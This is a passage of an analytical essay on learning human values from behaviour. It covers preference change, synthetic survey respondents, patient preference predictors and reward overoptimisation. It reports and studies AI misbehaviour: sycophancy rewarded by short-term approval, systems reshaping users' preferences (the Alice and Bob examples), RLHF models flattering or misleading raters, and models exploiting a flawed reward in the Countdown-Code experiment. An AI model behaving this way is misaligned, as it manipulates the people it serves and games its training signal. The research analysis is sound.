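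An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI has not published data comparing the same users' first impressions with their views some weeks later, so the episode does not show how far the two diverged. It does show that users' approval in a small trial, which led OpenAI to overrule experts, was poor evidence for a change that reached hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not undo what people had already done with the new model's encouragement.

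Some people later regret following an AI system's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Among severe cases, the risk of distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of all conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

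In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of the December conversations that people had acted against their values. They consider this a lower bound, because many people who regret something never return to say so.

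A system that learned from these ratings would therefore do more of what some people regret. But the study did not track whether the people who gave a thumbs-up later had regrets, so we cannot tell from it how many approvals they would have withdrawn. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to somebody else.

Social media offers evidence over longer periods. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stop using it. These people did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. That would be surprising if the hours they had spent on it measured how much they valued it.

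The length of a trial can also decide its result. Suppose a news feed with honest headlines gets 10 clicks a day from each reader. Switching to clickbait raises this to 13 on the first day, but disappointed readers then click only 8 times a day. A two-day trial would favour clickbait, by 21 clicks to 20, while a three-day trial would favour honest headlines, by 30 to 29. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar case and reports that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring recommendations that take later effects into account.

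### How values change over a lifetime

A person's considered preferences may also change over years. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that separates preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Short-term wants can change within hours, for example when someone is hungry or short of money. Commitments that are part of someone's identity guide behaviour for much longer, and abstract values such as security or benevolence are relatively persistent. A week of behaviour provides plenty of evidence about short-term wants but much less about abstract values.

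The same review reports that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and peers, while older people give more weight to close relationships and emotional stability. Long-term studies of personality find that people tend to gain self-control during adulthood. Surveys find that values differ between generations, but this need not mean that individuals change much. Kanwal and Tran cite the explanation that people form their core values early in life, and that a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones.

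These findings show the direction of change more clearly than its speed, so a system cannot use them to determine how long it can rely on what it has learned about a particular person. But they are a reason to treat a 17-year-old's taste for novelty as less permanent than a 60-year-old's attachment to family, even if the system has observed both people for the same length of time.

Making a choice can also change what a person prefers. People often come to like the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. A system that records the choice and asks about it later may get a confident answer that its own question helped create.

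### Preferences that the system changes

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then asks it to ignore this and order fast food. In one version, the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

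To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. The total reward over *H* steps is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t)$$

where *s* is the situation and *a* is the system's action at each step *t*. This sum has no definite value until somebody decides which θ to use. Using the person's state of mind at each moment sounds natural, since that is the person living through it. But suppose a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by converting him.

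Looking further ahead helped with clickbait, but here it makes the problem worse, because a system that considered only the first step would leave Bob alone. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction carries the same risk, since a system can raise satisfaction either by serving people better or by making them easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts and find faults in all of them. The table gives six.

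| Whose judgement counts | Reason for using it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | The system gains nothing by changing their later wishes | It may hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | It may pay to convert Bob |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system may win them over by any means |
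| The person they would have become without the system | People can still change naturally | The system cannot help them improve on that |
| One chosen version, such as a better-informed self | It can correct for mistakes | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version they might become | The system acts only if none of them would rather it did nothing | Often the system can do nothing at all |

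Of the other two, one lets the system look only one step ahead, and the other forbids it to change how the person's preferences would have developed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the third row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering or misleading them.

Even the first row does not rule out harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would hate the life. A system that serves his present ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

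Influence also makes the evidence less reliable. Once the assistant has eased Alice's worries, every burger she enjoys seems to confirm that it inferred her preferences correctly. Watching her for longer only adds observations of preferences it helped to shape. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with and without the system. A developer could estimate the average difference by withholding the system from some randomly chosen people, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without it over the same period.

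Even if we knew the difference, we still would not know whether the influence was good. A tutor who gives a bored student a love of mathematics also changes what the student wants. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical structure can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the situation it is taken to represent.

### Which self should count

The case for following the present self's preferences is that only the present self can be asked. Later selves may live with the consequences, but their approval means little if the system has shaped them. A better-informed self would avoid mistakes that the person makes now, but nobody can observe its choices. The system has to estimate what that self would want, so an error in the estimate might never be discovered.

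Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones and treat the impulsive self's as obstacles. One objection is that this is paternalistic. People may sincerely prefer silly videos to the improving book they say they ought to read, and what they endorse on reflection may partly be what they think sounds respectable. A system that discounts whatever it classes as impulse can replace the user's idea of a good life with its designers' idea.

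Sharma and colleagues worry about systems that give people what they approve of in the moment, but they also warn that an AI system that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that person, even when the aim is good. In their view, people have to discover their values for themselves. They do not object to people deferring as such, since adults sometimes choose to let somebody else decide.

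The charge of paternalism is weaker when the person has asked for restraint. If Alice asked the assistant to help her resist fast food and it later refuses to order her some, it is following her own instruction, not a theory about her true interests. But the order is her instruction too, and a more recent one. Anyone who defends refusing has to explain why a decision she made while worried about her health should bind her now. Yet if the assistant gives way as soon as she is tempted, it is unclear why anyone would ask it for this kind of help.

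Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is unclear what serving a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This replaces a question about Alice's true self with one about what an assistant owes her, which people can discuss and settle in advance, though it does not settle what to do about her burger. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People generally manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of which wishes count.

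The objection to paternalism applies to overriding choices that a person has made, not choices that a system has predicted. If the woman tells the assistant to destroy the boxes of family papers, keeping them would override her decision, even if she might regret it next year. If she has only thrown away five letters, she has decided nothing about the boxes, so putting them in storage doesn't override any decision of hers.

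## Using a language model's prior knowledge to fill gaps in the sample

The assistant sorting the family papers started from even odds, as if it knew nothing about people. But if it runs on a language model, it has learned from a great deal of human writing, including memoirs and family letters. Suppose it can infer from this writing that nine in ten people who keep family papers for years value them. After allowing for an unusual week, the five discarded letters favoured indifference by about 5 to 1. If the assistant had started from odds of 9 to 1 that she values the papers, the letters would have lowered those odds to 9 to 5, which still makes it more likely than not that she does.

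The strongest reply to worries about small samples is that a system which already knows a lot about people may need only a few observations to infer the values of a new person or group. This reasoning is sound probability theory, but it helps only if the system's prior knowledge is accurate.

### How many observations a prior is worth

Suppose the assistant wants to estimate the share of old documents that the woman would keep. It can express its prior as a number of imaginary observations *S* with an average of μ. After *n* real observations with an average of *x̄*, its estimate is

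$$\frac{S\mu + n\bar{x}}{S+n}$$

A prior with μ = 0.7 and *S* = 100 has the same effect as having already watched her keep 70 out of 100 documents. If she would keep about 70%, the prior saves the assistant roughly 100 observations. If μ is wrong by *d*, the error remaining after *n* observations averages *Sd*/(*S* + *n*). The table shows how many observations are needed to reduce this error to 0.05.

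| Strength of the prior (*S*) | Prior wrong by 0.1 | Prior wrong by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 110 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

A system with no prior would have a typical error of 0.05 or less after 100 observations. A confident prior that is badly wrong is therefore much worse than none. If a prior gives a possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because updating only multiplies the probability already there.

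Observations also never correct a prior if they cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, as with the woman's years of quietly storing the papers. Prior knowledge is most useful in such cases, but nobody would notice if it were wrong.

The strength of a prior should therefore depend on how accurate it has been elsewhere. For a share near one half, a random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 0.5/√*n*. A model that typically misses by ten percentage points is about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people, and one that typically misses by five points is about as accurate as a sample of 100.

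### Synthetic survey respondents

Researchers draw on a language model's knowledge of a population by describing a person to it, for example with their age, education and income, and asking it to answer a survey question as that person would. They call these simulated people synthetic respondents.

Some of the evidence is favourable. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that used 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human respondents. Its synthetic shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys, although the surveys asked about hypothetical rather than real purchases. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that language models have also predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters.

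Many tests use results that the model may have read during training. Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people, avoided this by forecasting 14 US Senate races five weeks before the 2026 elections. As Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* explains, the firm created 1,000 fictional voters per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate how each would vote. The forecasts missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Halving these figures gives the error in each party's vote share, which makes the synthetic voters about as accurate as a random sample of 145 voters in each state and the polling averages about as accurate as a sample of 244.

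That is respectable for a method that asked nobody how they would vote. But the forecasts were on average 5.7 points too favourable to Republicans, compared with 3.8 points for the polls, and adding more fictional voters would not remove this bias. The synthetic voters also understated most differences between groups, and were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Elections are arguably an easy case, since party loyalty strongly predicts how somebody will vote.

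In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a less favourable comparison using "digital twins", synthetic respondents that each stand in for a particular real person. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

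*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered on behalf of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. So where a survey exists, using a model to estimate how groups differ can make the estimates worse. The result does not show that models would be useless where no survey exists, because the average came from real respondents.

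The models in Ratto's study were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the people a developer would want a model to fill in for. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, so a developer could not fix the problem by scaling all the differences by the same amount.

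Simple statistics can also beat language models at predicting individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a lookup table based only on demographics predicted 58.9% of people's answers to the American General Social Survey, and none of the four language models did better. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, when the models had to give a single answer, they were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the equivalent table.

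### Typical answers and missing people

Even when a model gets the average right, it can make people seem too alike. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares predictions for 22 new survey questions with the answers people later gave. The table shows four of the questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | Predicted average | Real average | Predicted variance | Real variance |
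|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of business on the community | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Use of public transport in the past 30 days | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| How long windows were open | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Walking in the past 30 days | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The model's prediction about walking would be a particularly bad prior. The real average is more than two of the model's standard deviations from the prediction, so a system that relied on this prior would treat an ordinary person as a rare exception.

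*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) offers an explanation for this mixed record. A language model's answers for a given profile match people's expectations much more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. This would make the model useful for ranking options or comparing groups whose stereotypes are accurate, but unreliable for estimating how much people differ. A system that trusted such answers could conclude that nobody in a group objects to something when a sizeable minority does.

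The accuracy of a prior also depends on who wrote the text the model was trained on. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested models on 59 countries and found that the models simulated people from wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Adding information to the prompt often improved both overall accuracy and equality between countries. Training the models on preference data did not systematically improve either.

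Sometimes a synthetic sample leaves people out. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) describes a panel whose "teenagers" were all nineteen, because its set of profiles contained nobody younger. In the real survey, the group ran from ten to nineteen, and only 15.5% of it was nineteen. The synthetic answers differed from those of real nineteen-year-olds by 7.45 points and from those of people aged eighteen and under by 12.89 points. There were only 75 real nineteen-year-olds, so which gap is larger is more certain than the size of either. The finished estimate for "teens" would not, on its own, reveal that ages ten to eighteen were missing.

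Partial pooling, the other method in that comparison, combines a small group's own answers with the pattern across all groups. It gives the group's answers more weight as their number grows, as with *S* and *n* above. With a sample of 100, partial pooling had an error of 9.7 points for teenagers, compared with 13.1 for the synthetic panel.

### Simulating one person

A longer record of a person might help a model get beyond the stereotype. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The simulated individuals' answers to the General Social Survey matched the participants' answers about 69% of the time. Participants repeated about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Simulations based only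 on demographics matched about 58% of the time, or 71% as accurately as the participants, so the interviews added about 11 percentage points.

Later tests on more varied questions were less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was based on one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own answers averaged 0.20. At that strength, a twin's answer accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

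InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the research, gives accuracy scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Digital twins with the full record scored 0.748, a model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and one with no personal information scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all the improvement over chance came from the model's prior knowledge of people in general. The full record raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so it helped somewhat to tell people apart.

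The novelty of the questions may explain part of the difference between the two projects. *Probable but Not Valid* cites another study, in which a model trained on past rounds of the General Social Survey predicted individuals' missing answers well but did less well on questions that nobody had been asked before. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight likewise judged the models "severely lacking" on new questions of public opinion. High-stakes decisions often raise questions that the person has never answered.

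### Representatives that speak for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested AI agents that take part in discussions on people's behalf. In the main study, 746 American participants helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself.

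On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single model. Representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single model and direct participation on a separate satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% on a fairness questionnaire. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately.

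This is good evidence that people accept such representatives, but weaker evidence that the representatives predict people well, because the study did not compare what each agent said with what the same person would have said in that discussion. People's preferred budgets also shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average after a direct discussion and by 13.9 after one in which an agent spoke for them. An agent that faithfully defends what someone said in the interview may therefore be defending a view that the person would have given up.

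Influence also depended on things other than people's values. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, an agent moved the group's budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or spoke later. The choice of language model also affected an agent's influence. Anthis and colleagues recommend using representatives to amplify people's input, not replace it. If the result is a draft policy, participants can read it and object before anyone adopts it.

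### Patients who can no longer answer

Doctors deciding whether to continue life support for an unconscious patient, who cannot object, usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and relatives or other representatives tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

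This record led bioethicists to propose a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested also training a language model on the patient's own writing and records. Such a system might help patients who have no close relatives and relieve families of some of the burden of deciding. It would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when the relative deciding stands to inherit.

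A predictor could beat relatives on average and still fail the same patients every time. Suppose 80% of people with a certain condition would refuse a ventilator. A system that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for relatives, but it is wrong about every patient who wants the ventilator. Now suppose a daughter says her mother would want it, and such statements are right 68% of the time whatever the patient wants. Her statement favours treatment by 0.68 to 0.32, or about 2.1 to 1, which is not enough to outweigh the prior odds of 4 to 1 against. The probability of refusal would still be about 65%, so the daughter's testimony could never change the system's prediction. About a third of patients whose daughters said this would be denied a treatment they wanted.

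Critics object to using statistics about other people to decide what happens to a patient, even if the prediction is usually right. A personalised predictor partly answers this objection, because it uses what the patient wrote. But the digital twins gained little accuracy from hundreds of personal answers, so a system trained on a patient's emails might still be relying mostly on general patterns among people like her. Doctors also cannot discover most of its mistakes afterwards, because the patient may die without saying what she wanted. If many hospitals used the same model, they would all repeat its mistakes, whereas mistakes made by families vary.

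The American public is wary too. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. The survey had no question specifically about predicting the wishes of unconscious patients.

The system is less objectionable if it searches the patient's records for evidence that people can assess. For example, it might find a message in which she described her father's last weeks on a ventilator and said she would never want that. This is an observation that her family and doctors can read for themselves, whereas a refusal inferred from her age and religion is only a prior. If the system combined the two into a single probability, people couldn't tell how much of it came from her.

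### Checking a prior against real people

A developer can check a prior about a group by asking some of its members. A random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is enough to detect a mistake as large as the one about walking, but not a five-point bias. The developer has to check each group and each kind of question for which the system will use the prior. Checking 20 groups this way takes 2,000 people.

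If the prior passes, it can reasonably stand in for further observations of that group, weighted by its measured accuracy. It still does not show what a particular member wants. *Necessary for What?* (2026) notes that evaluations have found that synthetic respondents can approximate overall opinion while misrepresenting how people differ. A sound estimate that 90% of a group would approve also implies that 10% would not, but does not identify them.

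If nobody can check the language model's prior, a precise-looking estimate may hide that the evidence doesn't cover the group or question being estimated. Generating more synthetic answers would make the estimate look more precise without adding evidence.

People usually care more about diaries than about insurance reminders. With the family papers, the assistant can use this to decide which boxes to set aside and what to ask the woman first. But it has seen only five letters, and the rest of what it believes about her is based on what other people are like.

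## How small errors in inferred values grow when a system optimises for them

An assistant that copies what the woman does with old papers will make roughly the mistakes she makes, about as often. If it instead infers what she values and looks for the act that scores highest on those values, it may do something she has almost never done. The same record of her behaviour can therefore justify copying her but not maximising the inferred reward.

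### One misjudged case in a hundred

Suppose the assistant has a long record of how she dealt with boxes of papers and has inferred a value for each way of doing it.

| What she did with the box | Share of the record | True value to her | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted it carefully | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Sorted it in a hurry | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Sent it unopened to a clearance firm | 1% | −10 | 2 |

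The inferred reward is exactly right in 99% of cases and off by 12 in the other 1%, so its average error over the record is only 0.12. An assistant that copies her mix of behaviour earns about 0.40 per box, as she does, whatever it believes about the clearance firm. An assistant that maximises the inferred reward sends every box to the firm, expecting 2 per box and getting −10. Careful sorting would have earned 1, so the assistant's regret is 11 per box.

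Best-of-*n* sampling lies between the two. The assistant draws *n* acts at random, with the probability that she would choose each one, then takes the one with the highest inferred reward. With *n* = 1, it copies her.

| *n* | Chance of choosing the firm | Average inferred reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.09 | −0.05 |
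| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | −5.97 |

A little optimisation helps, because it replaces hurried sorting with careful sorting. More optimisation mainly finds the act that the assistant has misjudged.

### Low average error, high regret

Let ε be the average error of the inferred reward over the record. For any policy π, let *C*(π) be the largest ratio between how often π produces a case and how often that case appears in the record. The average error that π encounters is then at most *C*(π) times ε. If π\* is the truly best policy and π̂ is the best one according to the inferred reward, the regret of π̂ is at most

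$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi)\bigr)$$

The inferred reward can underrate π\* by at most the first part and overrate π̂ by at most the second. In the example, *C* is about 2 for careful sorting and 100 for the clearance firm, so the limit is about 12.2, close to the actual 11. For an assistant that copies her, *C* is 1, and the error it encounters is the same as the error measured on the record.

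Fluri and colleagues prove two results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough average error guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the data. And for any error limit developers set in advance, there is some realistic distribution of data on which a learned reward can meet that limit and still produce a policy with high regret. With the record in the table, an average error below about 0.005 would guarantee regret below 0.5. If she had sent only one box in 10,000 to the firm, the same misjudgement would produce an average error of 0.0012, but the regret would still be 11. Testing the inferred reward on more boxes from the same record would give a reassuring result in both cases.

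More data would correct the misjudgement if it came from chance, although only one new box in a hundred would help. More data might not correct it if the human model is wrong or the reward model is too simple. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the case where the reward model is too simple. In RLHF, people usually compare answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning began. Even with unlimited comparisons, training finds the reward model that best fits people's judgements of those earlier answers. If no available reward model fits people's judgements perfectly, this one will generally not be the best fit for the answers that the language model gives later.

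A small error can also do great harm if the system can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a world with an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1 and a goal worth a large number *M*. Reaching the goal commits the system to a very long spell in the ordinary state. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state a value of one twentieth of *M*, the policy that maximises it stays in that state permanently and earns a true reward of −1 at every step. An observer could easily make this kind of mistake about a commuter who hurries to the station every morning, by inferring that the commuter values being at the station rather than using it to get to work.

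### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective omits some of the attributes of the world that a person values. More of each attribute is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so the system eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the objective.

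That may not matter much. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it does:

1. For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, full optimisation pushes the person's utility below any chosen level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every objective that omits at least one attribute and increases with those it includes, however it is optimised.

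Suppose the woman values free space in the house, *s*, and family records, *m*, and gaining a unit of space means losing a unit of records, so *s* + *m* cannot exceed 0. Her utility is 2 − *e*⁻ˢ − *e*⁻ᵐ, so each matters more as it becomes scarcer. The assistant maximises space alone.

| Free space | Family records | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −5.5 |
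| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |

The first step is an improvement, so anyone watching only that step would conclude that the objective was sound. If a cousin held copies of enough papers to keep *m* from falling below 0, the assistant would stop at the best balance, and the second condition would fail. If a unit of space were always worth twice as much to her as a unit of records, the first condition would fail, and she would gain from every further step.

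How much information would a reward function need before a very capable system could safely maximise it? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a minimum for rewards that judge only outcomes. They treat performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what a system could achieve knowing nothing about the world or about people's values. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there harmlessly. The minimum number of bits is

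$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\bigl(v \,\|\, u\bigr)$$

Here *v* is the safety threshold and *u* is slightly above the average result of maximising an arbitrary reward. *D* measures how far apart they are, treating each as the probability of a yes-or-no event, and *p* is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome if it tried. With *v* = 0.5, *u* = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons.

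This figure depends heavily on the assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalisation within each cluster and none between them. Human values are surely more regular than that, since somebody who wants one diary kept probably wants the others kept too. A system with even a tiny amount of information can also improve on the uninformed baseline if some uninformed policies are better than others and it optimises gently enough.

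### Measured curves of true and learned reward

Researchers can rarely measure what people value, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. The large model labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and a language model then optimised the smaller models' scores. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores, which represented the true reward, rose at first and then fell.

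Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. With *d* as its square root, the gain in true reward from best-of-*n* sampling followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the size of the learned reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is gone at α/β, which corresponds to four times the KL divergence. They fitted this formula with up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how much.

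Random noise alone would not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then, on average, the true reward rises by half as much as the learned reward, and never falls. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as a badly misjudged rare case.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four environments and found that in some cases the true reward dropped suddenly, rather than gradually, as the agents became more capable. Steady results from a weaker system may therefore give no warning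 of a sudden drop in a stronger one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing law for data. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

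where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* random draws improves very slowly as *M* grows. If every answer is relevant, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from data by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that *K* should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data justifies the same small addition to *K*.

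They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For their smallest learned reward model, a curve based on the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in *M*. A curve in ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The pattern persisted when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

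Optimisation doesn't always find the flaw in a reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf language models on an exploitable reward and used the true reward only to evaluate them. Two learned to exploit the difference between the two rewards. Fine-tuning before this training could prime models that had not exploited the difference to do so. Two of them then exploited it in more than 96% of final tests, while another almost never did. The reward came from a computer check rather than human behaviour, but the experiment shows that an imperfect reward can be useful as long as the system does not discover how to exploit it.

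### Staying close to the evidence

Developers often subtract a penalty from the learned reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence from the original policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each act by *e*^(r/λ), where r is the act's inferred reward. In the record of boxes, careful sorting outnumbers the clearance firm by about 50 to 1. With λ = 1, an assistant would still favour careful sorting by 18 to 1. With λ = 0.25 the odds are about even, and with λ = 0.1 it would favour the firm by 445 to 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that, in general, the impact of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early.

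Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a different penalty can guarantee an improvement over the observed behaviour. They start from a learned reward that correlates with the true one in the cases that people's behaviour produces. Let ρ be this correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations over those cases. If a policy gains *G* in learned reward, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

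$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \rho\,G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy's cases depart from the observed ones, and it grows very quickly when a policy concentrates on rare cases. With ρ = 0.9, raising a case's share from 1% to 2% subtracts about 0.04 from the guaranteed gain, while choosing that case every time subtracts about 4.3. The KL divergence grows much more slowly. Always choosing a one-in-a-million act gives a KL divergence of only about 14, but a χ² of nearly a million.

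Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on the situations a policy reaches, as well as the acts it chooses, and found that they improved true reward in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. The penalties guarantee only that the system does better than the observed behaviour, not that its regret is low. This is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' finding that similar mismatches between error and regret persist under common penalties. Other designs limit optimisation more directly. A quantilizer, for example, chooses at random among the familiar acts it rates more highly.

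Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider holding fixed every attribute that the objective omits. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the system has to know which attributes those are. In the example of space and records, the assistant could not create any space.

### Fresh feedback

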